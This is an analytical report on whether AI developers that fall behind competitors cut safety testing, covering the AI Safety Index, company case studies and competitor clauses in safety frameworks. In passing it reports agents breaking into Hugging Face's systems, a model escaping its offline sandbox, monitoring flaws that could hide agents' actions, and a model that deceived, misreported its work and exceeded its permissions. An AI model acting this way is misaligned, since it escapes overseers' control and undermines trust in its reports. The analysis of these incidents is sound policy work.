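A reader replied that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to use more computing power for each answer by running the same underlying model several times and choosing the best result. If the underlying model is safe even when a malicious user builds such a system around it, OpenAI's version should be safe too. Mahajan and his co-author accepted that Pro probably worked this way and added a correction. They also learned that other people had raised the issue for earlier Pro models.

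The reply weakens their complaint but doesn't settle it, because repeated attempts can make a system more capable. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2 and n = 8, this is 83 per cent. A system that could always identify a correct answer would therefore succeed about four times as often as the model does in one attempt. Real systems can't always identify the correct answer, so the improvement is usually smaller.

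OpenAI had recognised this effect itself. In the GPT-5 system card, it said it had tested the Pro version on biological tasks because the ordinary version was close to the company's threshold for high risk. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and his co-author thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely, mainly because of the safeguards around OpenAI's closed models.

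GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore good evidence that a leader can publish too little, but weak evidence that OpenAI skipped necessary tests, since it may have run them without telling anyone. For the same reason, a follower's failure to publish is weak evidence that it skipped tests. DeepSeek, for example, may have tested V4 without disclosing it.

### Other explanations for low scores

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. Z.ai, for example, has published no safety framework, but it told the institute that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year and could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Outsiders probably wouldn't know this without the institute's survey. However, the institute can't verify such claims, so a company that writes good documents may look safer than it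 is.

If we drop the information-sharing domain and average the other five domain grades, the only change in the ranking is that Alibaba and Z.ai swap places. But those five domains also depend heavily on what companies publish, so this doesn't rule out disclosure as an explanation.

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey got the five highest scores. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit directly and also gives the reviewers less evidence. The effect may not be large, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba, which didn't. Causation could also run the other way, because a company with little safety work to report has little reason to answer.

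Mistral objected to the index, telling AFP that it didn't suit the company's way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, and a developer may see little point in training a model to refuse harmful requests when anyone can undo that training. But open release makes thorough testing beforehand more important. When OpenAI released an open-weight model, it fine-tuned a copy on dangerous biological and cyber tasks to see how dangerous the model could become in the worst case. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

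Open weights also can't explain xAI's F, since its recent models are mostly closed. And being behind may lead companies to release weights, since that is one way followers win users. If so, comparing only open models with each other would hide part of the effect we are looking for.

National rules differ a good deal. Chinese companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and label generated content, and can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. China has no binding national rule yet on frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. A company that expects instructions from the government has less reason to write voluntary commitments, so the institute gave reviewers background on Chinese law. The institute thinks the rules raised Z.ai's score, because the company's grade largely reflects them.

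Regulation may help explain the Chinese scores, but it can't explain the overall pattern. The five American-owned developers' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66 under much the same national rules, and they rank in the same order on safety as on capability. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws.

Differences in money and staff are harder to rule out as an explanation. Writing a safety framework or running a biological test costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. Z.ai says its safety centre has more than ten technical staff who work on protecting current products. OpenAI and Anthropic listed many research teams but gave no staff numbers. Mistral and DeepSeek may be unable to afford as much safety work, but that explanation is less plausible for xAI, which has enormous computing resources. The institute found no evidence that xAI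 had a meaningful safety team.

Some companies may care less about the danger, whatever their position in the race. Anthropic says it began as a safety research laboratory, while Mistral's leaders have consistently played down frontier risk. The two companies would probably have behaved differently even if they had been equally capable. But a founder's stated beliefs are a poor guide in xAI's case. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported a Californian safety bill, yet his company received an F. Reviewers noticed that Meta took frontier risks more seriously after a change of leadership. That change, rather than Meta's position in the race, may explain its better score.

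Finally, a weaker model may need less testing. If Mistral's best model is too weak to give useful help with a biological weapon, leaving out a biological test does little harm. The index's absolute standards don't account for this. Mistral still needs some evidence that its model is that weak, but a result from a similar model could provide it with little extra work.

None of these explanations accounts for every low score, and the causes could differ by company. DeepSeek's score could be low because of secrecy and open weights, Mistral's because of its leaders' beliefs, and xAI's because of bad management. Nine companies are too few to separate so many causes statistically. The comparison also misses any pressure that affects every company. If a close follower makes the leader cut its tests too, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the difference between the two will understate the harm.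 No company scored above a C+, and the top four have all weakened earlier promises to pause.

### Data that would isolate the effect of being behind

Different kinds of data would help with different explanations:

| Possible cause of a low score | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Poor disclosure | Independent records of every safety test, published or not |
| No answer to the survey | New grades for all nine companies using public evidence only |
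| Open weights | Identical tests on open and closed models from the same developer |
| National rules | More leaders and followers operating under the same law |
| Small staff or budget | Safety work as a share of all staff and computing power |
| Leaders' beliefs | Safety spending before and after a change of leadership, with no change of position |
| Less capable models | Grades that compare each company's tests with the dangers its own model poses |

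Safety staffing and spending need particular care in comparisons, because a safety team can be small either because the company has few employees or because it cut back on safety, for example by moving half of the team to product work after losing the lead. Tracking the share of staff and spending that goes to safety over time would distinguish these cases, but a single headcount wouldn't.

Repeated measurements of the same companies would also remove many of the differences between them. Suppose a company's safety score at a given time is

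score = a + b × gap + c

Here a stands for everything about the company that stays the same, such as its country or its founders' beliefs. The gap is how many months it is behind, b is the effect of each month, and c is how generous the reviewers are in that edition. If we subtract one edition's score from the next, a disappears:

change in score = b × change in gap + change in c

If a company fell three months further behind and its safety score dropped by 0.3 more than the scores of companies whose position hadn't changed, b would be −0.1 per month. We can't estimate b reliably from the two editions of the safety index, because capability scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable, and xAI and Meta's survey responses changed at the same time as their positions in the safety ranking. Even a good estimate of b could be misleading, because a badly run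 company might lose both its lead and its safety staff without deliberately cutting back on safety.

Internal test schedules would be better evidence. Suppose a company plans six weeks of safety tests but ends them after three because a competitor has released a stronger model. The original plan is about the best estimate we can get of how long the company would have tested without that pressure. If the same release surprised both leaders and followers, we could compare how much each cut their testing.

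Outside auditors could collect this information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors who only check whether a company has a safety policy would mostly reproduce the index. To add to it, auditors would have to record planned and actual test dates, who approved each change and the reason given, and publish the results in a form that allows comparison between companies.

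## What AI companies did when they fell behind

AI companies rarely publish how long they planned to test a model or how long they tested it. Without those records, the best evidence comes from following one company as its position relative to competitors changes. The effect of falling behind is still hard to isolate, because the company may also replace its managers or adopt a new strategy, and a public scandal can make a company more careful whether it is ahead or behind.

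### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced a capable chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 and kept it almost entirely in-house. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release it and left to start their own chatbot company. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

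In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023, the newspaper described a company presentation on how Google would "recalibrate" the amount of risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google also set up a review process called the Green Lane to speed up approval from the employees who check whether its products are fair and ethical.

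Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to the American and British public in March. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had urged the company not to launch Bard, and that Bard had given another employee scuba-diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, overruled team members who had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.

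Being behind is the best explanation for why Google sped up its reviews. It did so within weeks of a competitor's launch, and its managers wrote that they were reconsidering how much risk to take. Google had the same chief executive before and after the change, and it had suffered no serious accident with a chatbot.

Google was behind mainly in products, though. LaMDA may well have been about as capable as the first ChatGPT, but hardly anyone outside the company could use it. Google's earlier reviews may also have been overcautious and the faster ones reasonable, since Bard's mistakes were mostly embarrassing. But Google probably would have reviewed Bard for longer if ChatGPT hadn't been released, and in that case it was still cutting corners as defined here.

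By the spring of 2025 Google had caught up. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, and the model immediately ranked first on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until 16 April. It explained the delay by saying that it considered the release experimental, and said it had tested the model for safety. The first card was short and did not mention Google's safety framework. Google told Time magazine that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release.

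In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise of openness it made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Google was ahead this time, so being behind can't directly explain why its model card was late. Its release strategy probably explains the delay, because calling a widely available model experimental let Google put off the documentation until it had a final version. Its lead was also insecure, and OpenAI released o3 the same day Google's card appeared. Google may also have kept habits it formed while rushing to catch up in 2023. But its safety work had grown considerably since then, and by 2025 it included tests for dangerous capabilities that the company had no framework for when it launched Bard.

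### xAI and the push for users

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to compete with laboratories that had a head start of several years. xAI moved fast from the beginning, releasing the first Grok that November after a few months of development, including two months of training. The company says that in 2024 it installed the first 100,000 processors of its Colossus data centre in 122 days and the next 100,000 in another 92.

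A company can build a data centre quickly without testing its models any less. The main complaint about xAI's Colossus data centre was air pollution, because xAI ran gas turbines there before it had permits for them. Local officials said at the time that temporary turbines didn't need permits.

xAI was slower with its safety documents. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but missed that deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4 without a system card, one day after Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. The card came more than a month later, as The Verge Today notes. xAI published it on 20 August, 42 days after the release, along with the final framework.

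xAI was briefly in the lead when it released Grok 4 without a model card, so its late start is a weak explanation for the omission. Artificial Analysis gave the model 73 points on the version of its index then in use, compared with 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November, when xAI was no longer clearly ahead, it released Grok 4.1 and its model card on the same day. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI in July, and that criticism probably explains the improvement better than any change in xAI's position.

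xAI was behind in users the whole time. Until the end of 2025, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's App Store. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025, and that he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counts how long people talk to Grok.

xAI's rules on sexual content changed at about the same time. The company had originally told the staff who label Grok's outputs to skip sexual material, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that rule for some of them. It also asked staff to sign a waiver accepting that the work might be traumatising. xAI also released a flirtatious companion called Ani, which was instructed to behave jealously and keep users talking.

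Two interviewees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. In early December, three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recounts that a coalition of fifteen groups asked officials in August 2025 to investigate the image tool Grok Imagine. An engineer, Devin Kim, claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders,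 according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

Grok Imagine was part of a separate app in August, but in December xAI built image editing into X itself, where anyone with an account could use it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The California attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported, and British and European regulators opened their own.

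xAI gained from the episode, at least in the short run. Grok entered the top ten free apps, and its average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72 per cent higher than in the same period of December. X then restricted image editing on the platform to paying subscribers, and its revenue from in-app purchases on mobile rose 18 per cent in a day, according to Virginia's lawsuit as reported in FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

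Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, so the state would have to prove at least 400,000 violations for these penalties to reach $1 billion. It also wants the companies to give up any profits from the violations, which would remove some of the reward for breaking the law.

Virginia's attorney general makes the argument about followers almost word for word. He alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits on Grok Imagine while the company trailed its competitors in market share. No court has ruled on these allegations. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* points out that both states rely heavily on news investigations, so the allegations add less to the earlier reporting than they might seem to. For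 example, the figure of two or three safety staff in Virginia's complaint matches the one in The Washington Post and may well come from there.

Shortly before the lawsuit, state investigators tested Grok and found that they could still use it to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without being asked about consent. When Grok refused a request, its reply included the words that had triggered the filter and alternatives that worked.

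xAI had announced restrictions in January 2026 and advertised new jobs in AI safety. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make such images even when the user stated that the person had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called, said in a statement quoted by HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and that it reports offenders to the police. The scandal evidently changed what the company promised, but it had a limited effect on what Grok would do.

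Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Musk wrote that some departures were part of a reorganisation to work faster. Former employees gave The Verge a different account, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises their complaints about sexual content and missing safety standards. One, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, called xAI "stuck in the catch-up phase" and said it never managed a big step beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had released. Another said Musk wanted a less restrained model because he regards safety as censorship. Musk replied publicly that safety is everyone's job at the company, and that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams either.

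xAI had fewer users than its rivals, which explains when it loosened its rules and why it cared so much about attention. Musk's own views seem to better explain why it chose sexual images and kept its safety team so small. After he bought Twitter in 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent worldwide and its safety engineers by 80 per cent, according to Australia's online safety regulator. He began those cuts before xAI existed, at a company that wasn't competing in AI. Google was also short of chatbot users in early 2023 and hurried to catch up, but it didn't offer to make images that undressed people.

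### A follower that waited

Meta was close to the frontier in July 2024, when it released the open-weight model Llama 3.1. Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta had entered a specially tuned version on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second, while the version people could download ranked 32nd.

Two months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta also put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

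Some of what Meta did in 2025 fits the worry that companies that fall behind may cut back on safety. In May, NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90 per cent of the reviews in which staff assess a new feature's risks to privacy and society. The change would let product teams release updates sooner. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. In August, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

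Meta's work on catastrophic risks became more thorough. Its first safety framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but Llama 4 came with only a brief description of tests in these areas. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, under a fuller framework that also covered loss of control. It reported the model's risk levels before and after adding safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that a nearly finished version recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated this finding and decided before the release that it was no reason to withhold the model.

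In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed Muse by several months for further safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). ETV Bharat describes Muse as an advanced model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo"* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. If Muse is the agent, the delay makes commercial sense, because such an agent acts on a person's behalf, often with access to private accounts, and few people would keep using one that leaked their messages.

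Zuckerberg made much the same argument. He wrote that people will reject agents that don't do what they ask, that companies face heavy liability for harm, and that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. On this view, a follower should do more safety work to catch up. But an agent can do what its user asks and still harm someone else. Grok did what many of its users wanted when it undressed strangers in images, and downloads rose. The incentive Zuckerberg describes applies to faults that bother customers, but it applies to harm to others only to the extent that courts make the company pay for it.

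We also have only his word for why Meta delayed the release. Meta has not published the original release date or the faults it found, and companies often delay products that don't work well enough. He wrote the post three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and he used the delay to argue that each company can set a safe pace by itself.

If his account is accurate, Meta is a clear counterexample to the claim that followers always hurry. New leadership and a new kind of product seem to explain its behaviour best. The revelations of August 2025 may have contributed, although they concerned chatbots' conversations with children more than the risks in Meta's framework. Falling behind mattered indirectly, because it led to a change of management. Meta hired Wang after Llama 4 failed to keep up, and the new managers published more about safety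 than the old ones.

### DeepSeek under peer review

DeepSeek has been behind for nearly its whole existence, so we can't compare its conduct with how it acted when it led. It did publish more about safety on one occasion, but being behind can't explain that change.

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025, about six weeks after the full version of OpenAI's o1 came out. R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. The accompanying paper described the training in detail but contained almost no safety results.

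DeepSeek had given R1 some safety training, which led the model to decline some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored about 64 per cent, and DeepSeek wrote that it could have scored more than 70 per cent without that training. Some of the refusals may reflect Chinese political rules, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek was willing to accept worse performance for safety in the usual sense.

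Within days of R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests with an automated jailbreak, and R1 refused none of them.

In September 2025 Nature published a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. DeepSeek had added a long set of safety results after referees asked for more information. It rated R1 without a separate filter as moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o from May 2024, and reported that the filter made the system considerably safer. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks worked well on R1. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so the results without it are more relevant to an open release.

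DeepSeek published the safety results 240 days after the weights, mostly because a journal asked for them. The company was still a follower, with the same founder and open-weight strategy. The Future of Life Institute found no published biological or cyber risk tests for V4, so DeepSeek seems to report on safety mainly when someone whose approval it wants asks it to.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

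OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The company was still at or near the front in May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

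Competitors came much closer the following year. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to test new models, and that some had less than a week for o3. A person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

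Automation may explain part of the reduction, since software can run thousands of test questions on a model overnight. Automation is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and those may be the ones that took two months to find.

These reports are often cited as evidence that leaders cut testing too. GPT-4o supports that claim, but by April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on LMArena, so OpenAI was arguably a follower, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI had shortened its tests before it lost the lead and kept them short afterwards. Having a close competitor seems to have been enough to make it cut testing, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

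OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, three years after Google did. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports of his memo, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December with a system card for the main version. It is unclear how long OpenAI tested the model, but at least some of the extra speed came from moving people off other projects.

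The time between a model's release and its safety results is one of the few measures that outsiders can check:

| Model | Release | Developer's position | Delay before safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Follower | 240 days |
| OpenAI's deep research tool | February 2025 | Leader | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Leader | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Leader, briefly | 42 days |
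| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Follower, briefly | None |

A follower took the longest to publish its document, but the next three longest delays were at companies that were in the lead. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show that leaders generally publish later than followers, only that a late document is a poor sign that its developer was behind. Late publication still prevents outsiders from checking the tests before people start using the model.

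Outside testers were still short of time in 2026. Some said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed these problems to the fact that access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it.

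Testing has become harder partly because of competition, but also because models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them, and because good tests have become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cyber test would need unpublished software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. The testers who complained about time did not say whether leading companies or those behind them gave them less.

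### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026 while it was at or near the front. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

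The next incident came on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network settings and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with any internal use that involved tools.

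OpenAI used the 11-day pause to build offline training environments and have teams of its own agents try to escape from them, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Some found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

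Outside organisations have only partly checked OpenAI's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

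Incidents explain these pauses better than OpenAI's position in the race does. Each pause followed a specific failure, and OpenAI had led before without pausing. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it also faced angry outsiders and possible legal trouble.

OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra differently, acting on its own test results before release. On 28 September it dropped plans to release the model in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

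Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said OpenAI had tried to make the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on without permission. The model's faults would annoy paying customers as well as endanger others, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, much as Meta had with Muse. Regulators and the press were also watching after a summer of incidents, so another one would have been especially damaging. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model a year earlier.

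The eleven-day pause seems to have done the company fairly little harm. It lasted less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a developer typically spends in first place, and by November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second on the Artificial Analysis index. A company that depends on its next release to raise money might find a pause of the same length much harder to manage.

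## Safety policies and laws that depend on a company's position

Several AI companies have stated in writing what they will do if a competitor is less careful than they are, or close behind them. Even if never used, these clauses are evidence that the companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards. Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds based on revenue and computing power instead, which affect late entrants in less obvious ways.

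### Clauses about less careful competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI made an exception in case another developer's system reaches one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

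- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up

OpenAI said it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception still drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

Another passage could have a similar effect without requiring the three conditions. When OpenAI's internal advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider how much risk other companies' models already create. A careless competitor could therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standards.

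In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This exception is looser than OpenAI's, which requires a dangerous system to exist, because it could apply as soon as competitors failed to adopt similar rules.

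Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Meta measured this against what people could already do with existing tools, including other AI models. If a competitor's open-weight model already gave the same help, Meta's model might never reach the highest level. Meta has since adopted a fuller framework.

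Anthropic, which scores best on the AI Safety Index, also had such a clause in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

### How a careless follower can lower a leader's standard

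Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a serious cyberattack, and the leader's safeguards stop 99 of them. A few months later, a follower releases an equally capable model that stops only 40 of the 100. If everyone refused by one model tries the other, and the two models' refusals are independent, the follower's model helps 60 people and the leader's helps an average of 0.4 of the remaining 40. The total rises from 1 person a year to an average of 60.4.

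The leader's strict safeguards also block honest security researchers, who can now go elsewhere. To win them back, the leader considers relaxing its safeguards so that they stop 90 per cent of attackers. The total number of successful attackers would rise from 60.4 to 64. This is an increase of only 6 per cent, but the 3.6 additional attackers are more than three times as many as succeeded before the follower's release. OpenAI did not specify which comparison it would use to decide whether an increase is "meaningful".

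The follower might later improve its safeguards until they also stop 99 per cent. If the leader stayed at 90 per cent, about 11 people a year would then get help from one of the two models, compared with 2 if the leader had never relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI's third condition would require the leader to tighten its safeguards again, because they would no longer be stronger than the follower's. But if the follower had published the weights of its earlier, less protected version, that version would stay in circulation, and the leader could keep citing it to justify weaker safeguards.

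In the AI race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a leader takes fewer precautions because the follower might overtake it. But a follower can trigger these clauses even if it has no chance of winning, as long as its model becomes dangerous enough. Reaching that point may take only a few months. OpenAI first classified a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and open-weight models have been only months behind on cyber tasks. Open-weight models are also the easiest to check because anyone can test them, so late entrants that publish their weights are the most likely to trigger OpenAI's exception.

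The conditions protect the public only if OpenAI applies them strictly, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it without clearly meeting the framework's standard for safeguards against the model misbehaving, and argued that the standard's wording was ambiguous. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

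Followers also interpret their own rules loosely. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Neither company needed a competitor clause to avoid its own rule.

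OpenAI may not keep the competitor clause in the new version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began replacing the old version in August because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

### Anthropic's pause and the size of its lead

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to having certain safeguards in place, or pausing, if a model reached a given capability. Version 3.0 replaced much of this with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

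It also made the promise to pause depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. According to Semafor, the company no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in April, it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

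Even if Anthropic has a significant lead, its promise to pause may not last long, because pausing uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and regards anything over two months as significant. If its competitors continue at full speed, a one-month pause cuts its lead to two months, and the commitment lapses. Leaders have typically lost first place after about seven weeks, so they may seldom be far enough ahead for a long pause. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without seeing what its competitors have in-house.

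The result resembles the race models, in which a leader can put more into safety the further ahead it is, but Anthropic has written this relationship into its policy. A follower with the same policy would never have to pause.

### The case for not stopping alone

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sets out two arguments for the change. Anthropic says that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that the company could not sensibly make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

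The second argument is that the old policy made honesty harder, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to a ruinous pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

The first argument is much stronger when the only close competitor is careless. In November 2026, the companies just behind Anthropic were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also came second and third on the July safety index. If Anthropic had stopped then, the lead would probably have passed to a company with a somewhat lower score rather than to xAI.

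It also assumes that staying in the race doesn't make the other companies hurry. Suppose the risk of a disaster would be 10 per cent with Anthropic in front and 12 per cent with OpenAI in front. Carrying on then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. But if Anthropic's presence makes every company cut its testing, and that adds 3 points, Anthropic would do more good by stopping.

In Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a single company that adopts the pace of a common rule achieves much less than the rule would if it bound everyone, but its competitors do slow down somewhat in response.

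The argument about honesty is a good reason not to let a company decide for itself whether it has crossed a threshold that triggers an expensive pause. Dropping the pause would solve the problem, but it would also defeat the threshold's purpose. An outside evaluator could make the decision instead.

Any company that thinks itself more responsible than its competitors can use the same defence, and most companies probably do think this. The safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in 2024, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose promises reduced returns.

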